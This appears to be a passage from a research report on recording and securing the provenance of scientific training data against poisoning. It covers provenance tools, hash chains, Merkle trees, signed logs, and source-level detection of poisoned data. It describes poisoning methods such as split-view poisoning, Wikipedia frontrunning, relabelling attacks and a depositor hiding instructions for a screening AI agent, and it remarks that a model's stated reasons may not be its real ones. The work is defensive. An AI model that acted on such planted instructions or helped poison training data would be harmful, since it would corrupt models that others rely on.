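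The same researchers developed PROV-ML, which adds machine learning terms to PROV. It has terms for training, validation, evaluation, the settings of a training run, and the resulting models. It can also describe parts of a training run, down to one epoch (a pass through the training data) or one batch (the small group of examples the model learns from at each step).

The researchers tested ProvLake and PROV-ML on a model that identifies geological structures in seismic images for the oil and gas industry. A backward query from a trained model could find the coordinates and oil basin of the survey behind its training data. ProvLake extracted the coordinates from the raw files, but geoscientists had supplied the basin's name. Each training run produced about 15,000 events, two for every batch, which the example queries used to find how long batches took and how large the model's errors were.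 PROV-ML can also record which part of the dataset a batch used, the information someone investigating poisoning would need most, but none of the seven example queries retrieves it.

yProv4ML asks less of its users. It is a Python library from the University of Trento and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and it saves its records in a PROV format. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *yProv4ML*, describe how a researcher opens and closes a run with one call each. The library then saves the environment variables and the list of required software libraries by itself. The researcher chooses what else to log, including the dataset, the changes made to it, the model's settings and its results. In the sample code, which trains a model to read handwritten digits, the programmer logs by hand that the images were randomly rotated. Without that line, the record would not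 show the rotation. The developers mention tracing the contribution of each training sample as possible future work.

A provenance record that depends on researchers' choices can be wrong even if everyone is honest. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents a newer version of yProv4ML in which the library treats each logged item as an output unless the researcher marks it as an input. If a researcher logged a training file and forgot to mark it, the record would list the file as an output of the training run, and a backward query from the model would miss it.

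### Recording workflows and AI agents

Many laboratories run their analyses through a workflow system, a program that carries out a series of steps and passes files between them. Such a system often tracks which step ran on which file and can produce much of the provenance record automatically. Workflow Run RO-Crate is a common format for these records. In this format, a folder holds a description of the run along with the inputs, outputs and code, or references to them.

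*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) defines three versions of the format. Process Run Crate describes programs that someone may have run one after another by hand. Workflow Run Crate describes a whole workflow as a single unit, and Provenance Run Crate adds the individual steps inside it. The paper also maps its terms to PROV's. It distinguishes the plan for a workflow from the record of its run, which matters for security because if a contamination screen appears in the plan but not in the detailed record of the run, either someone skipped the screen or the recording failed.

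Six workflow systems can export the format, and they differ in how much they fill in:

- **Galaxy**, which is aimed at biologists without programming experience, exports the workflow, its input and output files, and the parameter values.
- **WfExS** also records the web addresses from which it fetched data, together with hashes of the files, which would reveal any change since the run.
- **Sapporo** lists the input and output files but does not connect them to their roles in the workflow.
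- **Autosubmit**, a climate research system, does not track inputs and outputs at all, so users have to declare them, along with the authors and the licence.

COMPSs, a system for supercomputers, adds the inputs and outputs automatically. StreamFlow is the only one of the six systems that exports the most detailed version.

Leo and colleagues ran the same analysis of prostate tissue images on two workflow systems. The two records were almost identical, and a separate tool could use them to repeat both computations automatically. A reviewer can likewise test a recorded filtering step by rerunning the program on the same input and comparing the result with the recorded output. This works only if the program and its input are still available and the program always gives the same output for the same input. The origin of the data is harder to test because depositing data is not a computation that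 a reviewer can rerun.

Leo and colleagues' other example uses the Common Provenance Model, an extension of PROV for data and physical samples that pass between organisations. Each organisation documents its own part of the history and links it to the parts before and after. A chain like this could connect a genome deposit to the sample collection and sequencing behind it, which repository staff seldom see.

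Flowcept, from Oak Ridge, can also record work that no workflow system controls. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (Souza, Skluzacek and colleagues, 2023) describes one of its methods, in which background programs collect information from tools researchers already use, such as MLflow, which tracks training runs. Researchers do not have to change their own code, but someone has to write an adapter for each tool and register the tools to be watched. If a person changes a file through a route that nobody is watching, the change is not recorded.

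The other method is to add a short marker above a function in the code. Flowcept then captures the function's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample record from a chemistry workflow. The task calculated the energy of one carbon–hydrogen bond and took less than a tenth of a second. The record contains the two molecular fragments, the resulting energy, the start and end times, the processor load, and the name of the machine within the Frontier supercomputer, but no person's name.

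*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends Flowcept's records to AI agents, which can choose the next step in a workflow themselves. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool use or language model call as an activity. Each model call is linked to the prompt it used and the response it generated. Developers have to mark each tool in the code and send model calls through a wrapper. The software then records the prompts, the responses, and the model's name, provider and settings. The first implementation records only an identifier and a name for the agent itself, although the data model allows other details, such as the versions of the agent's tools.

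The PROV-AGENT paper demonstrates its system on a workflow modelled on metal 3D printing, in which an agent consults a language model to choose the settings for each layer. Each decision feeds into the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. The record lets an engineer trace a strange decision back to the prompt, the response and the sensor readings, and forward to the later layers it affected. If an agent screened deposits for the invented corpus, the same kind of record could show what it had read before accepting one, including any instruction that a depositor had hidden in the description. The recorded response might also include a reason for the decision, but a language model's stated reason is not always the real one.

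Ordinary provenance records can omit details an investigator needs about such decisions. In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) points out that a record can show that task B followed task A without explaining why B ran instead of C. If a model made the choice, the record also needs the model's version, its input and the rule or threshold applied. Suppose a quality model scores every deposit in the invented corpus, and the pipeline keeps those above 0.8. An investigator would need both the score and the threshold to tell whether a poisoned deposit scored well above 0.8 or passed only because someone had lowered the threshold to 0.5.

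*AgentTrails* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct provenance from the raw logs of agents that are already running without such tools, and to compare several runs in one graph. This avoids changing the agent's code, but anything missing from the logs will probably be missing from the reconstruction too.

### Dataset, file, record or training batch

PROV lets users decide what counts as one entity, such as the whole corpus or a single sequence. That choice determines which security questions the record can help answer.

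| Level of detail | What it would show for the invented corpus | Security question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A model was trained on version 2 of the corpus, which derives from version 1 | Which models used a version that turned out to be poisoned? | Which account supplied the poisoned data |
| File, with one file per account | The filtered file for account 417 derives from that account's deposit | Which models used this account's data, and which files should be removed? | Which of the account's 2,000 records are involved |
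| Record | A training sequence derives from one particular record in the deposit | Where did this sequence come from, and what other copies of it exist? | When the model saw it, and how often |
| Training batch | The model saw these records at this step of training | Which saved copies of the model are older than its first contact with the poisoned data? | Whether those records caused the misbehaviour |

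Tracking provenance by file, with one file per account, may be detailed enough for removing poisoned data. If 250 of account 417's records are poisoned, curators can delete the whole deposit, losing little of the corpus, without working out which records are poisoned. Later in the pipeline, however, a developer may mix data from all 5,000 accounts into a few large files. Provenance for those files is no more informative than provenance for the whole dataset, so the developer needs links for individual records, especially if one deposit produces several altered copies, as in Evo 2's pipeline.

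Batch records matter because the effect of poisoned data can depend on when in training it appears, as the protein experiments suggested. One pass through the invented corpus in batches of 1,000 would take 10,000 batches, and a full log would list all 10 million records. A developer might instead keep the exact version of the data, the code that chose the order, and the random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices). Someone could then regenerate the order when they needed it. Alnasir warns that records built around files may not adequately specify details such as training data versions, random seeds and tokenisers (the programs that cut the input into tokens).

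All the systems described above can record files, and ProvLake and Flowcept can also record single values or function calls. They could in principle record individual sequences, but the published examples mostly cover files, parameters and tasks. At the scale of a foundation model, the overhead of recording more becomes a serious consideration.

### A record is a claim

These systems were designed mainly to help scientists reproduce, understand and debug their work. ProvLake was built to explain how a model was produced, and PROV-AGENT was built out of concern that language models make things up. Both address unintentional errors, and both rely on the people and programs that produce the record not to falsify it.

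PROV itself provides no way to establish whether a statement is true. W3C treats derivation as "determined by unspecified means", so whoever writes the record decides when one entity derives from another.

Changing or deleting a single line of the worked record could mislead an investigator. If someone changes the attribution line from account 417 to account 2203, the backward query returns account 2203, and the investigator blames an innocent depositor. If someone deletes the derivation line, the forward query from account 417 returns nothing, so the deposit appears to have had no effect. An investigator who looked further would still see that the filter had read the deposit and written the filtered file, but an automated search for derivations would miss that link.

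W3C has published companion rules for checking PROV records. Rules of this kind can catch contradictions, such as a program using a file before the file existed, but neither of these edits creates a contradiction.

PROV allows a record to have its own provenance. A group of statements, called a bundle, can be attributed to whoever made them, and several bundles can describe the same thing. In W3C's example, a person involved in writing a document and W3C, as its publisher, each provide a history of it. A repository and a model developer could each do the same for a deposit, and any disagreement between their records would be worth investigating. However, a bundle's attribution is itself only a statement unless something like a digital signature supports it.

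Even without signatures, PROV is useful against an attacker who can only deposit data. This attacker can lie about the organism, the instrument and the laboratory, but the repository records the account and the date, and the developer's software records the filtering and training. The path from the model back to account 417 can therefore be correct even if everything the depositor wrote is false. PROV is much weaker against someone who can edit the developer's records, although that person would still have to make the altered records match those kept elsewhere, such as the repository's submission dates and the computing centre's job logs. This is a good reason to capture records automatically in several places, under the control of different people.

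### What the Evo 2 corpus and protein corpora publish

The Evo 2 team documented its corpus well at the level of the dataset, including the source and filtering of its eukaryotic genomes. This provenance record is written in prose, so a program cannot easily query it. It also doesn't identify the 1,672 downloaded eukaryotic genomes that, according to the published counts, did not reach the final set.

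The training data, called OpenGenome2, is public, so an outsider can look for a particular genome in it. NCBI gives each genome an accession number, a permanent identifier that leads to the submitter's name. A training sequence is therefore easy to trace if it kept its accession number when the data was cut, joined and copied. If it did not, an investigator can search the public archives for matching DNA. A stretch of several thousand letters will often point to one species, but it may match several deposits from closely related organisms. The search could single out a deposit that someone had altered if the archive still held the altered version.

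Even a successful trace may not identify a person, because the submitter of a genome is often an institution or a large consortium. DNA recovered from environmental samples is usually traced to a sampling project, and there may be no living culture of the organism that another laboratory could sequence to check the result.

Individual proteins in UniRef50, the collection used in the protein poisoning experiments, are easier to trace. UniRef50 groups similar proteins into clusters and names each cluster after a representative protein. The investigator can use that name to find the protein's entry in a UniProt database. The entry usually refers to the DNA record the sequence came from, which lists the submitter. The investigator needs to know which release of UniRef50 the developer used, because clusters and their representatives change. The developer also has to record whether the model trained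 only on the representatives or on other cluster members as well.

This trail usually doesn't lead to someone who studied the protein. Software predicted most of the sequences in UniProt from submitted DNA, and often assigned the proteins' names and functions by comparing them with other proteins. A record's sequence and description can therefore have different origins. The attack on ProDVa depended on the description, so an investigator would have to trace that separately. UniProt marks the evidence for many of its annotations, including whether a person or a program made them.

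UniRef supplied only about 3% of the protein clusters in the corpus for Biohub's model, ESMC. The rest came from MGnify, a European collection of data on microbial communities, and from the US Joint Genome Institute. Many of these proteins are known only from DNA in environmental samples, so tracing one back is likely to lead to the project that collected the sample, as with Evo 2's environmental DNA.

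## How can provenance records be made hard to forge?

In the example PROV record, changing one line shifted the blame from account 417 to account 2203. Several established techniques make such edits detectable, each covering a kind of attacker that the previous one would miss.

### A hash for every file

The simplest protection is to publish a list of hashes. If the developer of the invented corpus stores each account's deposit as one file, the list has 5,000 SHA-256 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 160 kilobytes in total. Anyone who downloads the corpus later can recompute the hashes and compare them with the list.

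*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that show what such a list can and cannot do. The first exploits image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions, so each user must download the images separately. Some of the domains in those addresses have expired, and whoever buys one can put any image at the listed address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different things at the same address. They found that US$60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, and that US$1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined.

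A hash published next to each address stops this attack if the user's software checks it and discards images that do not match. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. Two older datasets of faces had already published hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

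Strict hash checking also discards harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of one dataset with what was online in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it. Archives that number their versions largely avoid this problem. GenBank, for example, gives a corrected sequence a new version number, so the hash of version 1 remains valid for that version.

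Hashes do not prevent the second attack, which the researchers call frontrunning. Many developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia's articles that Wikipedia publishes. The English snapshots start on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software that makes them reads the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore predict, usually to within about half an hour, when the software will reach a given article, and can insert false text just beforehand. The snapshot keeps the false text even if volunteers remove it from Wikipedia soon afterwards.

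The researchers estimated from 18 months of edit history that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below that figure. Any hash of the snapshot would still match, because the false text was already there when someone first computed it. The researchers instead propose changes to timing, such as having Wikipedia read articles in random order or hold back recent edits until editors have had time to review them. A repository could similarly hold new deposits for a few weeks before including them in a bulk release.

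### Chains and trees of hashes

A provenance record grows as people work on the data, so a single list of hashes soon goes out of date. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 1 records account 417's deposit, entry 2 records Mira's filtering, and entry 3 records a training run. If someone changes the account number in entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2. Updating the stored hash changes entry 2's own hash, which then no longer matches the one in entry 3, and so on through the chain. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can therefore detect whether an entry was changed, deleted or reordered.

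Checking an early entry against the latest hash means working through every entry in between, which is slow for a corpus of 10 million records. A Merkle tree avoids this. To build one, a program hashes each record, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, is left, so changing any record changes the root.

With eight records, this takes three rounds. To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, someone needs to supply only three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The checker hashes record 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final value with the root.

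For the invented corpus, the first round reduces 10 million hashes to 5 million, the second to 2.5 million, and the 24th to one. The proof contains one hash from each round, for a total of 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. A full list of hashes would take 320 megabytes. Doubling the corpus adds only one hash to the proof. A laboratory that knows the root could check that its own record is in the corpus, unaltered, without downloading anyone else's data.

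*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) uses a Merkle tree to protect labels as well as data. The dataset contains about 9,600 recordings of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, about a quarter of the trucks in the training data, made the classifier mistake 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them would lower it by less than three percentage points. Misclassifying a rare disease in a medical dataset would likewise have little effect on overall accuracy.

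Each hash at the bottom of Dahme's tree covers a recording's identifier, its label and its files. If someone changes a label after the program builds the tree, the root no longer matches, and training stops before any data is loaded. Labels that were already wrong when the tree was built still pass the check. Dahme's conclusion that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence against these attacks seems too strong. The paper's own comparison of defences indicates that measuring accuracy separately for each class would also expose the relabelled trucks.

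### Signed histories

Someone who controls a whole hash chain can change an early entry and recompute all the later hashes. If different people sign the entries, the forger also needs their private keys. *The Case of the Fake Picasso* (Hasan, Sion and Winslett, 2009) describes a system built on this principle. It assumes that people have complete control over their own computers and may want to rewrite a file's history. Whenever someone saves a new version of a file, the software adds an entry with that person's identity, the changes and a hash of the new contents. The person's signature covers all of this and the previous entry's signature.

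One dishonest person cannot then insert or remove entries at the beginning or in the middle of the chain without detection. Two people working together cannot invent an entry for an honest third person because they lack that person's key. They also cannot remove an honest person's entry from between their own once another honest person has signed after them.

Entries at the end of the chain are easier to remove. Suppose account 417's deposit goes to a repository, then to a screener who records a warning about it, and then to Mira. With the repository's help, Mira could discard the screener's entry, take the repository's version of the file, and sign her own entry directly after the repository's. The remaining chain would look complete. Hasan and colleagues consider this impossible to prevent by technical means alone, because the people involved could always pass the file along privately.

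Their original system also doesn't record when a program reads a file, only when it writes one, so a model's history would not show which data the training program read to produce it. The journal version, *Preventing history forgery with secure provenance* (2009), reports that recording both reads and writes slowed ordinary work by 12% to 16%, compared with 1% to 13% for writes alone.

### Logs with outside witnesses

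If the screener in this example had also sent a copy of the warning to a public append-only log, Mira and the repository could not have made it disappear. People can add entries to such a log, but nobody can change or remove entries unnoticed. Many of these logs store their entries in a Merkle tree, which lets the operator use a short series of hashes to prove that the growing log still contains all the earlier entries unchanged.

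This proof is useful only to someone who knows an earlier root. Outside witnesses, such as universities, journals or funders, can therefore save the root at regular intervals. Each root is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the data, so a hospital could have its log witnessed without sharing patients' records. If the operator later rewrites an old entry, the new tree will not be consistent with the roots the witnesses saved. Witnesses who compare roots can also catch an operator who shows different versions of the log to different people.

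Dahme suggests publishing the root in a Git repository, on a blockchain, or in a public log like those Certificate Transparency uses for website certificates. Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, links versions by hash, but this provides little protection by itself. The owner of a repository can replace its whole history, and only people who kept an older copy would notice.

A log doesn't contain entries that nobody submitted, so a developer who relies on one should refuse to train on any file missing from it.

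### VAMP

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a system that combines hashes, signatures and a log. VAMP is adapted from a Microsoft system for authenticating news photographs and videos. Its main component is the manifest, a signed file that identifies a dataset, program or model and contains its hash.

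For a large dataset, the manifest can contain a separate hash for each chunk. If the chunks match the batches used in training, the training program can check each batch just before using it. But changing the batch size requires a new set of hashes, so the publisher has to prepare a set for every size a developer might want.

Manifests also record lineage. The manifest for a fine-tuned model can point back to the manifests of the original model and the fine-tuning data, which can point to their own sources. An investigator could follow these links from a model trained on the invented corpus back to account 417's deposit, checking a signature at each step.

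VAMP stores each manifest, or its hash, in a ledger that several organisations can run together on secure hardware. The ledger preserves the order in which people published manifests. Signatures alone do not, because signers can set their computers' clocks to any date. If a developer claims to have removed account 417's data before training a model, the ledger would show whether the manifest for the cleaned dataset was published before or after the manifest for the model.

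VAMP's guarantees depend on the security of every computer's operating system, the VAMP service, its database and tools, the ledger, and the organisations that issue certificates. Stokes and colleagues assume that all of these are secure, and argue that this is reasonable because they designed VAMP with security as the main concern. However, they also list insiders among the people who might alter training data, and an insider may have access to these machines. Someone who alters a dataset before its publisher creates the manifest would also succeed. Although the paper's title refers to preventing poisoning, its conclusion is only that VAMP mitigates one class of attack. The paper describes a working service but reports no trial against poisoned data.

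### Capture by the operating system or secure hardware

All of these protections assume that someone recorded the right events. A program that reports its own actions can leave some out because of a bug or tampering. The operating system is harder to bypass. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide, lists two Linux tools that use it to record provenance, CamFlow and Linux Provenance Modules. Both work inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to call whenever they open a file or send data over a network. The kernel's record can therefore show that a training script read a file its author never logged.

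A kernel's record is complete but hard to interpret. It can show that a program read 4,096 bytes from a file, but not that those bytes held part of a fungal gene. Investigators would therefore want to compare it with a record from a tool such as Flowcept and look for disagreements. An intruder who takes over the computer can also alter the kernel. Hasan and colleagues point out that only hardware with special protections can rule this out.

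Some processors can now run a program in a trusted execution environment, which isolates it from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses this hardware to protect the whole process of building a model. Atlas hashes everything that enters or leaves each step and runs the step inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor. It then uses a key generated in that environment to sign a record of the step. Each record includes the hashes of the records for the step's inputs, so the records form a chain, which Atlas stores in an append-only log. Before the next step begins, a verification service checks that the expected parties signed the records, that the data matches its expected hash, and that the approved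 software ran.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two kinds of language model, and it made training less than 8% slower. They call these tests preliminary, and they argue that Atlas is secure without having tried to attack it. Atlas is secure only if the log's operator and the verifiers can be trusted, and it does not cover physical attacks on the hardware. The researchers also say that attestation is still difficult to support on graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models. Many scientific models are trained at older supercomputing centres, where the job-scheduling software often cannot provide the detailed monitoring that Atlas needs.

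### Signing datasets and models

Atlas draws on several open standards and tools, mostly from software security, that a developer could also use separately. The table describes each one, following Spoczynski and colleagues, and adds a possible use for it in the invented corpus.

| Tool or standard | What it does | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation | Signs a model's files | A hospital checks that the model it downloaded is the one the developer released |
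| Sigstore | Issues signing credentials and keeps a public log for checking signatures | Small laboratories sign deposits without running their own system |
| SLSA | Sets levels of protection for building software and a format for recording how it was built | An auditor finds out how the developer built the filtering program |
| in-toto | Checks that the expected people carried out each step in the expected order | An auditor discovers that someone skipped the contamination screen |
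| C2PA | Provides a format for signed statements about a file's origin and edits | Each deposit carries its own manifest |
| SCITT | Describes a shared ledger for claims about a supply chain | Repositories and developers publish their records in one place |

Model signing is the easiest of these to adopt, since the developer only has to sign the finished files. It protects users from copies altered after release. However, the signature alone does not show which data the developer used, so a model trained on poisoned data could still carry a valid one.

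### Valid signatures on false data

A program that checks a signature needs only the data, the signature and the signer's public key. It hashes the data and tests whether the signature fits that hash and key. It doesn't check the organism, the instrument or the experiment, so it cannot determine whether the data is true.

A model can learn from poisoned data even when all the provenance information is correct. Suppose the owner of account 417 mixes 250 poisoned records with 1,750 clean ones and signs the deposit. The signature is valid because the owner did sign that file. The Merkle tree proves that the records belong to the corpus, the log shows when they arrived, and the hardware attests that the approved filter processed them.

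The signature still helps if investigators later find the poisoned records, because the owner of account 417 cannot easily deny submitting them without claiming that someone stole the private key. An insider authorised to sign for an institution can cause more trouble, because a false record then carries the institution's name.

A signature remains valid after the signer discovers an error in the data. When a laboratory corrects a contaminated genome and signs version 2, its signature on version 1 still verifies. An attacker who runs a mirror site could keep offering version 1, and a user who checked only the signature would accept it. The user's software also needs to look up the current version, preferably in a log that the mirror's operator does not control.

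### Signatures age

Scientists may use a dataset for decades, and a signature scheme can become insecure in that time. In 2009, Hasan and colleagues used 1024-bit keys for a scheme called DSA. Keys of that length are now obsolete for RSA, another widely used scheme. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* described a practical way to forge signatures for 1024-bit RSA keys.

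Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that AI agents working with cryptographers had made it easier to forge signatures from 1024-bit RSA keys. They also found an easier way to factor the keys, which reveals the private key. According to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, one forgery takes four billion queries, so the attack is still laborious. RSA keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. But an attacker who could forge an old 1024-bit signature could create a false manifest today and date it 2009.

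An append-only log provides some protection against someone who forges old manifests after their signature scheme has been broken. If a laboratory logged its manifests in 2009 and witnesses saved the log's root hash, a manifest forged later would be missing from the 2009 part of the log. The log relies mainly on hashes, which stay secure longer than most signatures. The owner of an archive can also re-sign its old manifests with a newer scheme, as long as this happens before the old scheme fails.

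Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break RSA at any practical key length, along with most other signature schemes now in use. Dahme therefore signs manifests with ML-DSA, a scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. Experts have had less time to test these newer schemes. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude found a weakness in HAWK, another such scheme, after experts had reviewed it for two years. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the US process for choosing new standards.

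At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a new method for attacking ML-DSA with a quantum computer. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that the method is useless in practice because it would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A panel of cryptographers nevertheless advised organisations to use the highest security level they can and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. For example, a manifest could carry signatures from two such schemes, so a forger would have to break both.

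### What official guidance recommends

Government agencies now recommend most of these protections in *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it. Much of the advice would also suit scientific repositories, which are not on that list.

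The guidance recommends that organisations keep provenance in a signed, append-only database, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed. They should sign original data with quantum-resistant signatures, and anyone who later changes the data should sign the new version. The software should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, it should stop the run so that staff can audit the whole database. The agencies also recommend processing data on secure hardware and having suppliers formally certify that their datasets and models contain no data known to be compromised.

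Some of these requirements would be hard to meet for a scientific corpus. Every lasting change to a piece of data, such as cropping an image, should create a new entry documenting it. For a genomic corpus, that could mean a new entry each time a program cuts a sequence or switches it to the opposite strand, and a foundation model's training data would quickly accumulate a large number of entries. The agencies also accept that organisations may need to delete old material, which conflicts with using a database designed never to lose anything. One solution is to delete the data and keep only its hash, which proves that a particular file once existed without preserving its contents.

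The guidance adopts the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed for datasets made of web addresses. Curators should publish a hash for each item, and users should discard any item that does not match its hash. Wikipedia and similar sites should randomise the order of their snapshots or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. The agencies warn that reviewers may still miss subtle changes that look valid to a person but affect a model.

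Their advice on data crawled from the open web is more cautious, because no curator has checked an original version that a hash could protect. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. Organisations that cannot check such data themselves should avoid it for now. NSA also warns that signed metadata such as C2PA's cannot by itself show whether the content is true.

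## Can records of origin reveal poisoned data before it is used?

A valid signature shows which account supplied a record, but not whether the record is true. A developer can use signatures to group a corpus by source and judge each source's data as a whole. An attacker usually controls only a few sources, so poisoned records tend to share an origin. Testing each source's records together may therefore reveal poisoning that is too subtle to detect in a single record.

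### Leaving out one source at a time

The first defence built on this idea came from IBM Research. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, considered an attacker who wants to make a classifier less accurate. Their method uses a trusted set, a small body of data that someone has checked and assumes to be clean. It has four steps:

1. Divide the untrusted data into source groups, such as one group per sensor or user account.
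2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted set.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group. Then repeat the test for the next group.

An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests training examples one by one. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) traces it to a 2008 paper, one of the first on poisoning. One example among thousands barely changes a model, so its effect is easily lost in random variation. Testing a whole source at once makes the effect larger and takes fewer training runs. For the invented corpus, testing by source would take about 5,000 runs, one per account, while RONI would take at least 10 million.

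The method assumes the attacker cannot forge records of origin. This assumption can be reasonable even when the records are not signed. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who misreports credit card transactions but cannot change which account they were posted to. They also assume that the attacker controls only some of the sources and that the sources act independently, which is harder to guarantee when anyone can open an account.

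### Judging a source without trusted data

Some developers have no trusted set, because checking data takes expert time. For them, the IBM researchers proposed splitting each source's data at random into a training half and an evaluation half. To test a source, the developer must remove its records from both halves. Otherwise the source's own poisoned records would influence the test of whether it is poisoned.

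The researchers demonstrated this with a simple simulation. They generated 200 honest points, each with a value *x* and a label of 0 or 1. Points with *x* above zero were more likely to be labelled 1. They then added one compromised source with 10 points at *x* = 10 and 20 points at *x* = 1, all falsely labelled 0. These points moved the model's dividing line from about 0 to 2.84.

Removing the compromised source from the training data moved the line back to −0.20, almost the right place. But the source's points at *x* = 1 were still in the evaluation data with their false labels, so the corrected model's predictions for them counted as errors. Measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, and a developer relying on the test would have kept the poisoned source. When the researchers also removed the source from the evaluation data, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, which correctly marked the source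 for removal. A developer without provenance could not remove the source from both datasets, because nothing would connect its evaluation points to its training points.

Two compromised sources can still protect each other. The same group described how in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018), a follow-up on sensor networks. In their simulation, device A supplied false points that moved the dividing line to 4.54, and device B supplied others between the true line and the new one. Removing A moved the line back, so the model disagreed with B's points in the evaluation data and measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%. This made A look honest. B could use a similar trick to make an honest device look poisoned.

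The researchers propose testing every source again whenever one is discarded, since B's own data would eventually expose B. With n sources, this can take up to n² tests instead of n. Even with retesting, the method works only while most of the data is clean. In an experiment on handwritten digits, it stopped helping once a quarter of the data was poisoned.

### Results on small classifiers

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the trusted-set version on support vector machines, a type of small classifier, using artificial data with two features and two classes. The table shows some of their results, given as the percentage of a separate, clean test set that the models classified correctly. Guessing would get about 50% right.

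| Points per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Testing single points (RONI) | Testing whole devices | Trained only on honest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50.14 | 50.58 | 75.36 | 90.47 |
| 50 | 10% | 85.79 | 89.04 | 83.43 | 93.06 |
| 50 | 20% | 62.09 | 65.91 | 72.84 | 92.98 |
| 50 | 50% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 83.25 | 92.47 |
| 70 | 70% | 50.00 | 50.00 | 59.77 | 92.56 |

With 10 data points per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, the undefended classifier did no better than guessing. Testing whole devices recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, while testing single points recovered almost none. But with 50 points per device and a tenth of the devices compromised, the defence left the classifier less accurate than no defence at all. The attack had done little damage in that case, so mistakenly discarding uncompromised devices reduced accuracy more than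 the poisoned data did. The results were also uneven, because at 50 points per device the defended classifier did better with half the devices compromised than with a fifth.

The size of the trusted set mattered too. In a related experiment with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, the defence began to help at about 120 trusted points and came close to perfect detection at 280. There were only 1,000 training points, so the trusted share was large by the standards of a scientific corpus.

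Part of the problem was that the defence discarded a group if removing it raised accuracy at all, although removing an honest group can also raise accuracy slightly by chance. In the 2018 version, Baracaldo and colleagues measured how much accuracy changed when they removed a group-sized sample of trusted data. They repeated this 20 times, then discarded a group only if removing it raised accuracy by more than the average of these changes plus one standard deviation. With this threshold and 300 trusted points, the defence improved accuracy even when 70% of the data was poisoned.

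That threshold would be too low for the invented corpus. If chance variation follows a bell curve, about 16% of honest accounts will exceed it, so catching one attacker would mean discarding roughly 800 of the 5,000 accounts and their 1.6 million records. A threshold of three standard deviations would discard only about seven honest accounts, but it would also miss weaker poison.

### Giving sources different weights

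Discarding a source may throw away useful data. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) instead weight each source by how closely it resembles the trusted set. They measure this by the discrepancy, which is the largest difference between any classifier's error rate on the source and its error rate on the trusted set. If some classifier is wrong on 5% of the trusted set but 65% of the source, the discrepancy is at least 0.6.

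They then choose the weights that minimise

Σ *α*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *λ*√(Σ *α*ᵢ²/*m*ᵢ)

where *α*ᵢ is the weight of source *i*, *d*ᵢ is its discrepancy and *m*ᵢ is its number of records. The weights add up to 1. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted set, and the second favours using as much data as possible. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them.

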